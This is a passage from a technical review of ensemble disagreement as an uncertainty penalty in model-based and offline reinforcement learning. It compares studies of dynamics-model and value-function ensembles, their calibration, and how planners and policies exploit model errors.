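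The last two penalties compare the members' full probability distributions. One is the variance of the log-likelihoods that all the members assign to a next state drawn from a single member. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much a randomly chosen member's distribution differs from that of the rest combined.

Lu and colleagues ran two tests on the halfcheetah and hopper robots. In the transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on other datasets for the same robot, collected using different policies. The exploitation test is closer to what happens when an agent learns inside a model. They trained policies in the models without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and recorded their imagined rollouts. They then loaded every imagined state and action into the simulator to find the real next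 state. The table gives the rank correlation of each penalty with the squared prediction error.

| Penalty | Transfer, halfcheetah | Transfer, hopper | Exploitation, halfcheetah | Exploitation, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
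| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the other members | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Four of the six penalties ranked the errors fairly well, and the ensemble standard deviation was best or joint best in every column. MOPO's penalty, which ignores disagreement, was only slightly behind. These simulators are deterministic, so a network's predicted spread mostly reflects its own errors, and the result may not carry over to noisy environments. Pearson correlations for the same four penalties were lower, between 0.41 and 0.67.

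On halfcheetah, the correlations fell by about 0.2 in the exploitation test. This drop matters because a planner visits the kind of state tested there, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the field needs better penalties for such states. Even this test may overstate how well the penalties work, because its policies were trained without one. Training with a penalty favours errors on which the ensemble agrees, since a policy can exploit them without incurring much penalty.

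### Finding the largest errors

Across 30,000 imagined trajectories, the median error grew with the number of steps. But in individual rollouts, errors came as sudden spikes, after which the rollout often returned to states where the model was accurate. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the penalties detected the largest errors.

One of their measures is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen spike has a higher penalty than a randomly chosen ordinary step. An uninformative signal scores 0.5. The other measure is average precision, the share of alarms that are real, averaged over the possible thresholds. The results below are for the ensemble standard deviation.

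| Errors counted as spikes | AUC | Average precision | Average precision by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Largest 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Largest 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

For the largest 1% of errors, the signal was about 25 times as precise as chance, but roughly three in four alarms would still be false. False alarms do little harm if the response is a small deduction from the reward, but more harm if each one ends a rollout.

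The same penalties were worse at flagging states and actions far from the recorded data. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.79 for flagging the most distant 10%. Distance does not always track error. In one hopper rollout, the model predicted badly in a state that closely resembled its data and accurately in states that did not. Lu and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions outside the data may partly explain why model-based methods succeed. A penalty based only on distance would discourage an agent from using those predictions.

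### Ensemble size and rollout length

Adding members to an ensemble tends to increase MOPO's and MOReL's penalties, because both take a maximum and a larger ensemble gives more chances for an extreme value. A λ that suits five members may therefore be too strong for ten. The ensemble's standard deviation and variance changed much less. Lu and colleagues found that adding members could strengthen or weaken the correlation with true error, depending on the robot, the data and the penalty.

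Ni and colleagues argue that small ensembles are inadequate for long rollouts because compounding errors magnify any inaccuracy in the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. NEUBAY uses 100 members. It also normalises each network's activations, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so a rollout's distance from its starting state grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

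The spikes suggest that a longer rollout has more chances to go wrong, rather than steadily losing accuracy. If the penalty rises at the spikes, an agent can use longer rollouts than MOPO's. Lu and colleagues tried 20-step rollouts with the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty and an automatic rule for setting λ. With a single configuration for all twelve D4RL datasets, the average score was 49.0, 43% higher than MOPO's in the same code.

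Lu and colleagues then tuned the settings for each dataset separately. The average score rose to 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO, with ensembles of 6 to 13 members and rollouts of 5 to 47 steps. Like the 2020 results, these have the weakness that the tuning relied on real scores. The search selected the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine datasets and MOPO's measure on three, even though MOPO's measure correlated less strongly with error. Lu and colleagues attribute those three choices to the measure's less extreme values, so the distribution of a penalty may matter as well as how well it ranks errors.

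### When the ranking is right and the size is wrong

Disagreement can rank a model's errors very well and still be very poorly calibrated, as Singh (2026) found for a four-legged robot in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. The study tested a published dynamics model whose five-member ensemble supplies a MOPO-style penalty. Over 100 imagined steps, the length the method uses for training, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Disagreement also ranked the errors better than the step number did. This control is important because errors tend to grow along a rollout, so anything else that grows along it will correlate with them.

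If the ensemble's spread were calibrated and the errors were normally distributed, 68% of the errors would be within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of them were. The errors were larger than the spread implied even after one step, and the mismatch changed with rollout length.

Raising λ can correct a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but no single λ can correct one that is too small by a different factor at every step. Singh therefore rescaled the spread separately for each rollout length, fitting the scale on nine recorded episodes and testing it on the tenth. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation up to the right level, but not the share within two, so very large errors remained more common than the spread implied. The data cover ten 20-second episodes from one robot with one gait, and the published model may have trained on some of them.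 Singh trained no policies, so the effect of the poor calibration on an agent's performance is unknown.

The opposite fault, a spread that is too large, appeared in a comparison by Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*. They asked whether a single autoregressive density model could replace the ensemble. This model predicts the next state one quantity at a time, using each prediction to make the next, which helps when the quantities depend on each other, as the sine and cosine of the same joint angle do. It outputs a normal distribution for each quantity, and the standard deviation serves as the penalty.

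To measure calibration, they recorded where each real value fell within the predicted distribution. If the predictions are calibrated, 10% of the real values fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, 10% in the next tenth and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures the largest departure from this pattern, so 0 is ideal. The table shows the results for the hopper robot and the D4RL scores of agents that learned inside each model.

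| Dataset | KS, autoregressive | KS, ensemble | Score, autoregressive | Score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.134 | 0.217 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| medium | 0.056 | 0.233 | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| medium-replay | 0.065 | 0.190 | 70.6 | 29.0 |
| medium-expert | 0.059 | 0.227 | 64.2 | 32.1 |

The real values clustered in the middle of the ensemble's predicted distributions, so the ensemble overestimated its error. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's predicted spread was already well calibrated, and that combining the members added their disagreement to it. This result is compatible with Singh's, because Singh's penalty counted only the disagreement between the members' average predictions and left out their predicted spreads.

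The scores favour the single autoregressive model on three of the four datasets, but they come from one robot and three random seeds, and the researchers picked the best agent in each run by its real return. The calibration figures come from held-out parts of the same datasets, so they are weak evidence about states outside the data, where an agent most needs the warning. Over ten steps, the autoregressive model explained 50% of the variance in the random dataset, compared with 94% for the ensemble, but 96% in medium-replay, compared with 70%. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that one-step calibration mattered more for the scores because the agent learns from single transitions.

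### Close to the data and far from it

All these tests used models of physical quantities, such as joint angles and velocities. Many recent dynamics models learn from images instead. They compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how this list will change. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) examined disagreement in several such models for predictions five steps ahead on Cheetah, a simulated running task.

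In one model family, PreJEPA, five separately trained predictors share a fixed image encoder. Their disagreement ranked errors well on states and actions like those of the task policy, with a correlation of 0.678. On random states and actions, the correlation was 0.027, and its 95% interval included zero. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour, which is when an agent needs the warning.

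One possible remedy is to add a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis tried a score that weighted disagreement and distance equally, which improved the overall correlation within PreJEPA by 0.024. Vakalis then applied this score unchanged to three new models in each of two other families, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. TD-MPC2 learns with the help of the task's rewards, while LeWorldModel learns from video with no information about the task.

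| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

Adding distance made the ranking slightly worse in both families, by 0.020 and 0.028, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that distance from the data and prediction error are different things. Vakalis tested only one weighting on one task, and concludes only that engineers should recheck such a correction for every new family of models.

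The correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 cover a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations, so PreJEPA's near-zero result on random behaviour may not be typical. But pooling situations can inflate a correlation. If disagreement and error are both higher in unfamiliar situations, the overall correlation will be high even where disagreement ranks the errors poorly within each situation.

The answer also depends on which error the researchers measure. For three LeWorldModel models, Vakalis compared the predicted and real effects of the same actions. The overall predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part that carried the robot's speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A prediction that the actions had no effect on speed would have been more accurate. The members of an ensemble could therefore agree on nearly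 all of the latent state, and predict it correctly, but still give a planner wrong predictions of the one quantity the task depends on. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes the accuracy of predictions from their usefulness for decisions. The telescoping lemma leads to the same distinction, since it counts only errors that change value.

### Local error and trajectory-level error

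At each step of a rollout, the ensemble members receive the same imagined state and action. The spread of their predictions indicates how reliable the next step is from that state, but not whether the real environment would have reached that state.

Suppose a walking robot would fall at step 5, but the model predicts that it stays upright. From step 6 onwards, the rollout consists of ordinary walking, for which the model has plenty of data. The ensemble members agree, and each of their one-step predictions may be accurate, but the real robot would be lying on the ground several metres behind the imagined one. After step 5, the local error (the error of a single prediction from a given state) is small, while the trajectory-level error (the distance between the imagined and real trajectories under the same actions) keeps growing.

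Lu and colleagues measured local error by loading each imagined state into the simulator and checking only the next step. Singh's 100-step figures measure trajectory-level error, and this difference accounts for part of the poor calibration. The code Singh tested feeds every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step, which keeps their predictions close together. When each member continued from its own predictions instead, the imagined trajectories could diverge, and the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%, about half of what calibration requires.

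In principle, MOPO only needs to penalize the model's error at each step, because by the telescoping lemma the effects of these errors add up to the whole gap between predicted and real return. A large enough penalty at step 5 would therefore offset the robot's fall even if every later penalty were zero. But the models may disagree at only that step. If the penalty there is too small, later disagreement will not make up for it, because the rollout will by then have reached states similar to the training data.

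Some latent models seem to return to familiar states on their own. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the dynamics model used by the Dreamer family of image-based agents. The RSSM combines a memory of past observations with a random component. The researchers trained five models, each from a different random seed, on each of four simulated tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move). Each model had an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. To compare latent states with physical ones, the researchers added a decoder that converts latent states into body positions. The decoder hardly affected the agents' performance.

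They then started 50-step rollouts from the states with the lowest and the highest disagreement, ran the same actions in the simulator, and measured the average distance between predicted and real body positions. Each curve averages 500 samples per time step. The position error grew from both kinds of starting state. For familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low throughout. For unfamiliar ones, it began high and quickly fell to the same low level, even though the position error kept growing.

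Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect. The learned transitions pull imagined states towards latent regions with plenty of training data, whether or not the real system would go there. Once the rollout reaches such a region, the models agree, even though they disagreed at the start. A method that measures disagreement late in the rollout would treat these states as safe.

The effect also makes imagined returns too high. In a further test with 5,000 samples per time step, from 1,000 random starting states for each training run, the predicted rewards were consistently higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator. The model predicted rewards accurately when it received a real observation at every step and predicted only one step ahead, which suggests that the error came from the imagined transitions and not the reward predictor. Berger and colleagues propose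 that the familiar regions coincide with successful behaviour, so a rollout that drifts towards them also drifts towards high rewards. An agent that learns from its own imagined rollouts is then exploiting the model's errors with no visible warning.

For contrast, they examined an ensemble that predicts the physical state of the halfcheetah robot. From an unfamiliar starting state, its rollout became unstable, with high error and high disagreement. A penalty or threshold on disagreement can catch this kind of failure. The same safeguard may therefore work for a model of joint angles but miss errors in a model that learned from images.

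The evidence that error grows while disagreement is low is stronger than the evidence for the attractor. Berger and colleagues identified the attractor by plotting latent states in two dimensions, using the best run for each task, and they describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The physical comparison used one ensemble on one robot. Berger and colleagues also note that the decoder reconstructs body positions with limited accuracy, which may add to the measured error, although rollouts that started from familiar states and were corrected by real observations stayed accurate.

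They suspect the cause is how such latent models learn to compress images. If so, a better measure of uncertainty would not be enough, and the dynamics model itself would have to change. Vakalis found part of the same pattern in PreJEPA, whose imagined states moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories. However, the results did not establish the full attractor pattern that the study had defined in advance.

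### A running record of surprise

Since disagreement can fade while an error persists, an agent might do better with a signal based on its recent mistakes. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) looked for such a signal in the memory of a small version of DreamerV3, an agent that uses an RSSM. The study defines confusion as surprise that stays high for several steps in a row. Surprise is the KL divergence between the latent state the model predicted and the one it inferred after receiving the next observation.

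A simple classifier learned to predict from the model's memory whether surprise was above the median. Its output closely followed a running count of recent surprising steps, with each step weighted 5% less than the one after it. This count explained 80% of the variation in the output, while the current surprise alone explained 52%. The memory therefore carried a record of past surprises, although the model's training did not require one.

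The main experiment compared two groups of states. Current surprise was about the same in both, but the model's error in reconstructing its observation was nine times as large in one group as in the other. A separate test involved identifying unfamiliar inputs. The table gives AUC scores on the cart-and-pole task.

| Test | Classifier on the memory | Five-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| High or low surprise, ordinary states | 0.863 | 0.868 |
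| Large or small reconstruction error, equal surprise | 0.723 | 0.550 |
| Unfamiliar or familiar input | 0.49 | 0.966 |

The figures support the claim that each of the two signals detects something the other largely misses. Aadithiyan describes them as pointing in opposite directions, and the abstract puts the ensemble below chance in the main experiment, but the reported score of 0.550 is slightly above chance. A larger ensemble would probably not raise that score much. Going from two members to five left it at about 0.55, while the score for unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.867 to 0.966.

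This test differs from the one that found disagreement tracks error better than distance from the data does, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Aadithiyan held current surprise constant, which removes much of the error that disagreement would normally reflect. The result is also fragile. The classifier's average score in the main experiment was 0.65 on a reaching-arm task, but on a pendulum it was 0.40, so it ranked the groups there in the wrong order. The model has about 12 million parameters, far fewer than the full-size DreamerV3.

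The confusion signal was most useful for deciding when an agent should stop imagining and request a real observation. With the same number of requests, it caught more surprising events than a threshold on reconstruction error on two of the three tasks. A simple threshold on the previous step's surprise did about as well on the cart and pole and better on the pendulum, so the classifier improved on this simpler method only on the reaching arm. Aadithiyan also gave less weight to value estimates from rollouts with high confusion, which made the estimates worse. Ending those rollouts early made no reliable difference.

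## Can disagreement between value functions flag the states a planner exploits?

An ensemble of dynamics models measures uncertainty about what happens next, whether or not it matters for the task. Suppose a delivery robot's models disagree about which way a curtain will swing as the robot passes. A penalty on disagreement lowers this plan's score, although the robot earns the same reward either way. If the models disagree by only two centimetres about where a wheel will land at the top of a staircase, the penalty is small, but that difference may determine whether the robot falls. An ensemble of value functions can agree about the curtain plan and still disagree widely about the staircase plan.

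By the telescoping lemma, errors matter only if they change the value, so a spread of values is closer to what a pessimistic planner needs. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) similarly argues for working with values because the best action has the highest true Q-value, so uncertainty about Q-values bears directly on the choice.

Value disagreement is harder to trust than dynamics disagreement. Engineers can test a dynamics model on held-out transitions because the data record the true next state, but the data do not record the true value of an action under a new policy. The bootstrapping target r + γQ(s′, a′) also depends on an action a′ that may never appear in the data. Two value functions may therefore agree because both are right or because both learned from the same wrong target. Their disagreement at one state also depends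 on errors that bootstrapping has carried there from other states.

### Maximum, mean, minimum or lower confidence bound

Whether a planner favors or avoids actions on which the value functions disagree depends on how it combines their estimates. Suppose four value functions score action A at 10, 10, 10 and 10, and action B at 4, 8, 12 and 16. Both means are 10. A planner that uses the maximum scores B at 16 and picks it because of the disagreement. This can help an agent that is exploring, since trying B produces new data, but it doesn't help an offline agent. B scores 4 under the minimum and 5.5 under the mean minus one standard deviation, so both of these rules pick A.

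A planner that uses the ensemble mean scores A and B equally. But when it compares many actions, it tends to pick those that one or two ensemble members greatly overrate, as with plan B in the earlier three-plan example.

Taking the minimum of an ensemble's estimates works like a lower confidence bound whose strength depends on the size of the ensemble. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true mean, the lowest of ten is 1.54 below it, and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below it. An ensemble would need well over 10,000 members to reach four standard deviations. With an explicit lower confidence bound, engineers can set the number of standard deviations to four directly.

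*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these rules in agents that learn online. It added a planner that looks three steps ahead to MR.Q, an agent that learns a dynamics model but doesn't plan with it. The planner then chose the actions that went into the data, while the value functions still trained on targets that used the policy network's actions. With this mismatch, the value estimates rose above the real returns in nearly every environment, and performance fell on 16 of 17 tasks.

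An inaccurate dynamics model does not explain the difference. The same planner improved TD-MPC2, an agent with a similar design, on 12 of the 17 tasks, even though TD-MPC2's dynamics model had the larger error on 13 of the 17. TD-MPC2 overestimated its returns less overall, but its overestimation was still high on the five tasks where planning reduced its performance.

MRS.Q, the agent Chang and colleagues propose, takes the minimum of ten value functions, both in the training targets and when the planner scores a plan. The table shows how its scores changed when they altered this rule. Gym scores are relative to those of an older agent, TD3, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000.

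| Version | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q (score) | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 value functions (change) | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions (change) | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions (change) | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of two random members (change) | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
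| Mean of all ten when scoring plans (change) | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

In the last row, only the planner's rule changed, since the training targets still used the minimum. Scoring plans by the mean lowered the agent's score by about a fifth on Gym and a third on HumanoidBench with hands. It made almost no difference on DeepMind Control. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does less harm there because the rewards are smoother and episodes do not end early.

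### Shared and independent targets

In MRS.Q, every value function trains towards the same pessimistic target. This is a common design, but Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that it is flawed and can even make the final estimate optimistic. They compare two ways of training an ensemble to evaluate a policy π. With independent targets, each member i learns from its own estimate of the next state:

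yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′))

With shared targets, all members learn from the ensemble's lower confidence bound:

y = r + γ × [mean of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))]

After training, both versions score an action by the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. They differ only in whether the training targets are also pessimistic.

To compare the results, Ghasemipour and colleagues use a theory of extremely wide neural networks in which the effect of training has an exact formula. All the members have the same design and differ only in their random initial weights. For each recorded transition, consider the pair made up of the next state and the action that π would take there. Three quantities determine the estimates at these pairs:

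- The matrix C describes how the network generalises. Its entry in row p and column q is the change in the prediction at pair p when the target for transition q rises by 1.
- δᵢ is the part of member i's predictions that the data leave undetermined and that therefore still depends on its initial weights. It averages zero across members.
- B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … adds up the effects of repeated bootstrapping.

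If R is the list of recorded rewards, the lower confidence bounds after many rounds of training are

independent targets: BCR − (standard deviation of Bδᵢ)

shared targets: BCR − B × (standard deviation of δᵢ)

BCR is the estimate without any pessimism. With independent targets, the method subtracts a standard deviation, which is never negative. With shared targets, it first multiplies the standard deviations by B, which can contain negative numbers because raising the target for one transition may lower the network's prediction elsewhere. The amount subtracted can therefore be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

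For example, suppose that raising the target for transition 2 by 1 lowers the prediction at pair 1 by 0.8, and that no other target affects either pair. Let γ be 0.9, and let the standard deviation of δᵢ be 1 at pair 1 and 3 at pair 2. With shared targets, pessimism about pair 2 lowers the target for transition 2 by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which raises the prediction at pair 1 by 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.16. Pair 1's own penalty subtracts only 1, so its final estimate is 1.16 higher than it would be without pessimism.

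With independent targets, each member passes on its own error instead of a common penalty. If the leftover errors at the two pairs are unrelated, the standard deviation at pair 1 is √(1² + 2.16²), or about 2.4, and the method subtracts this amount. Uncertainty about pair 2 therefore makes the agent more cautious about pair 1, as it should.

Ghasemipour and colleagues generated random datasets to check how easily the bonus arises. Each state and each action was a list of 30 random numbers, and each dataset had five episodes of five steps. The value functions were linear, and γ was 0.5. In 221 of 1,000 simulations, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state-action pair. They excluded runs in which the value estimates might have diverged. The fault can therefore arise without an elaborate construction, but these simulations don't measure how often it occurs in real tasks.

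The guarantee for independent targets is also limited. It ensures only that the final score is never above the ensemble's mean, and an error shared by the members can make that mean too high.

### How well independent value functions perform

Ghasemipour and colleagues turned the independent version into an offline algorithm called MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients). It trains completely separate value networks, then trains a policy to maximise their mean minus four or eight standard deviations. An optional term, similar to CQL's, raises the values of recorded actions and lowers the values of the actions the policy is most likely to take.

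MSG did best on the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. The data show the robot running along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is for arriving near the goal, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs. The table gives scores for MSG with 4 and 64 value functions, and published scores for CQL and IQL, another offline method.

| Maze | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
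|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| umaze-diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Disagreement alone did not produce all of these results. With 64 members, the best settings varied from maze to maze and used the extra term on five of the six, all except large-play. On the standard D4RL robot tasks, MSG performed only about as well as well-tuned older methods, and going from 4 to 64 members made no noticeable difference.

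Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the extra term can be necessary when the data are narrow. If the data contain only expert behaviour, the value functions have no examples of bad actions to generalise from. The term can also be necessary where small deviations have large consequences, as with the hopper and walker2d robots.

Replacing MSG's targets with shared ones, based on either the lower confidence bound or the minimum, changed only two lines of code, but the agents then failed completely on the harder mazes. On the standard robot tasks, a four-member ensemble using the shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single value function. The shared minimum matched MSG with four members, but with 64 its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets.

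MRS.Q's success with a shared minimum doesn't contradict these results, because MRS.Q learns online and can correct an overrated action by trying it. Its tasks also differ from the mazes. The comparison suggests that the danger of shared targets depends on the setting, since even offline the shared minimum did well with a small ensemble on easier tasks.

With 64 independent networks, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs that take less compute, in which the members share most of their weights. One has a common network with a separate output for each member, and it trained at 88% of the single network's speed with 64 members. The three designs were competitive on the standard robot tasks but failed on the mazes with most settings. An ensemble's nominal size can be misleading, because members that share most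 of their weights may have little freedom to disagree.

### More members, or members that differ more

SAC-N, which An and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the shared minimum to a large ensemble. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) describes the method. All N value functions train towards the reward plus the discounted minimum of the ensemble's estimates for the next step, and the policy learns to maximise the ensemble's minimum. (Both steps also include a term that rewards randomness in the policy.) SAC-N often needs many value functions to perform stably, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

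An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, is meant to get more caution from fewer ensemble members by making them differ. Suppose two value functions both score a recorded action at 10, and both scores rise by 2 for each unit the action increases. The minimum score is then 12 one unit above the recorded action, so the policy moves away from the data. If one of the scores falls by 2 instead, the minimum one unit away is 8, and the policy stays at the recorded action.

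EDAC measures how similar the slopes of two value functions are by the cosine of the angle between their gradients with respect to the action:

similarity(i, j) = ⟨∇ₐQᵢ, ∇ₐQⱼ⟩ / (‖∇ₐQᵢ‖ × ‖∇ₐQⱼ‖)

The measure is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. EDAC adds the similarities of all pairs to the training loss, which pushes the gradients apart at recorded actions. Because of this term, the members tend to disagree more on actions farther from the data, whether or not their estimates there are wrong. This makes the policy cautious, but it makes disagreement a less direct measure of the uncertainty left by the data.

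Chenreddy and Delage change how the minimum is taken. SAC-N takes a separate minimum for each action, which in effect assumes that all actions could be as bad as their lowest estimates at the same time. Suppose one value function scores actions A and B at 10 and 0, while another scores them at 0 and 10. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability is worth 5 under both functions. But each action's minimum is 0, so taking the minimums separately gives the policy a value of 0.

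Their method, epistemic robust SAC, instead keeps a set of plausible Q-values for all the actions in a state together and scores a policy by its worst expected value anywhere in the set. SAC-N corresponds to a box that lets each action vary independently. A smaller set contains only the members' own predictions and weighted averages of them, which gives the random policy its correct score of 5. Chenreddy and Delage mainly use an ellipsoid based on the members' mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a policy that chooses the actions with probabilities p, the worst value in the ellipsoid is

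p·μ − k√(pᵀΣp)

where k sets its size. This is a lower confidence bound on the value of the policy as a whole, and it takes account of whether the errors for different actions tend to cancel.

Chenreddy and Delage's method is for a finite set of actions, unlike continuous control methods such as MSG. They illustrate the need for it with a machine that wears out over ten stages and an operator who decides at each stage whether to replace it. A cautious operator always replaces the machine early, so even a very large dataset contains no examples of an old machine that keeps running. They report that their method is more robust than ensemble methods on a benchmark built from this kind of data, recorded from cautious or risk-seeking policies.

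The paper also describes a general danger of shared targets. Every member is trained to fit the same number, so training can succeed perfectly by making all the members identical, and the measured uncertainty then disappears. Chenreddy and Delage advise preventing this with, for example, early stopping or a rule that preserves the members' initial differences.

### Acting on conflicting values during planning

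A planner can also subtract the disagreement from the score of each plan. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, do this with four dynamics models and two value functions. Each combination gives one estimate of a plan's return, which makes eight in all. The planner's score is

mean of the estimates − β × √(variance of the estimates / 8)

Dividing the variance by 8 would give the variance of the mean if the eight estimates were independent. But several share a dynamics model or value function, so the formula understates the uncertainty. Evers and colleagues acknowledge this but found that it caused no problems in practice. Their default of β = 10 subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations of the eight estimates.

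The planner uses the penalty only when it revisits old states to produce training examples for the policy, not when it chooses the agent's next action. The agent never carries out the revised plans, so experience cannot directly correct an overrated one. Once the policy has learned from an overrated plan, the error can also affect the value functions, because their targets depend on the policy's actions.

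Across eight tasks, the penalty helped only on those where an episode can end early. On a humanoid walking task, β = 10 worked best, and β = 30 was worse but still better than no penalty. Evers and colleagues therefore switch the penalty off for tasks that cannot end early, though they have not shown that this rule holds on other benchmarks. The rule fits Chang and colleagues' finding that taking the minimum mattered little on DeepMind Control. One possible reason for the pattern is that a single overrated action does more harm when it can end the episode.

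A planner can instead reject a plan when the value functions disagree, as MOReL does when dynamics models disagree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Text2Motion, which plans sequences of robot skills such as picking up, pulling and placing an object. A language model proposes skills, and a value function for each skill estimates its chance of success. The estimate can be far too high for an unfamiliar input, such as placing a dish that the robot isn't holding. Text2Motion therefore rejects a plan if the variance of an ensemble's estimates exceeds a calibrated threshold for any skill in the plan.

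These value functions avoid the main problem with value disagreement. Each one estimates the chance that a single skill succeeds, so it learns from observed successes and failures without bootstrapping. To score a sequence of skills, the planner multiplies these estimates along the states that a dynamics model predicts.

Text2Motion succeeded on 82% of a set of difficult tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier planners based on language models. This comparison doesn't measure the value of rejecting plans, because Agia gave all the planners the same rejection rule. A related experiment did test a rejection rule, but the rule used the estimated uncertainty of a single value network instead of an ensemble. The rule greatly improved the success rate in a packing task with objects in unfamiliar positions, such as tipped over or behind the robot. In a task where the robot used a hook to reach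 objects, the planner succeeded 97% of the time without the rule and slightly less often with it.

### Testing the warning itself

Most of this evidence is task scores, and a better score does not show that disagreement is highest where the values are most wrong. Li and colleagues found that a pessimistic agent may do well just by staying near good recorded behaviour. Chang and colleagues also measured overestimation directly and found much less of it in MRS.Q. But taking the minimum lowers all estimates, so it could reduce average overestimation even if disagreement were unrelated to the size of each error.

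Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates more directly. Their agents seek out uncertainty in order to explore, but they need the same signal as a cautious planner. In a simple curve-fitting task, the ten networks of an ordinary ensemble made similar predictions in the gaps between clusters of training data, so their disagreement would not have warned a planner there.

Their remedy gives each member its own fixed random function, g, and adds it to the output of a trainable network. The network learns to cancel g where there are data, but the members still differ elsewhere. In earlier versions of this idea, g was usually another random neural network. In the curve-fitting task, such functions were almost straight lines, so data on either side of a gap were enough to cancel them inside it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead build g from random waves, which vary too much to be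 cancelled this way. The members then disagree inside the gap, though their predictions there may still be poor because the waves don't supply the missing data.

How quickly the uncertainty grows away from the data depends on the wavelength, which engineers have to choose. The method also assumes that nearby states are similar. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more complex inputs.

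Bootstrapping creates a further problem. When a value function includes g, its trainable part learns as if the reward were

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The last two terms are random noise, and bootstrapping spreads it to the values of other states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore divide the trainable part into three networks. One learns the value from the real reward alone, and another learns to cancel g at recorded state-action pairs. The third learns how much uncancelled g lies ahead and carries that amount back to earlier states. Uncertainty can then spread through bootstrapping without disturbing the value estimate.

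The researchers collected data with a partly trained policy on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole. They then trained value functions to evaluate that policy, using either ordinary bootstrapping or the three separate networks. They labelled a fixed set of states as familiar or unfamiliar according to how often the policy visited similar ones. Uncertainty from the separate networks identified unfamiliar states better and correlated more closely with the real error in the values, for all the wave lengths they tried.

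This is evidence that value uncertainty can track value error, and that how well it does so depends on how the value functions learn. But the test used one task and one fixed policy, and no planner searched for overrated states. For dynamics models, Lu and colleagues found that the correlation between uncertainty and error could fall when policies had learned to exploit the models. A comparable test for value functions would have a planner search for the highest-scoring actions, then measure their real returns and check whether the ensemble had disagreed about the ones it overrated most.

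## Can values be badly wrong when the dynamics models are right?

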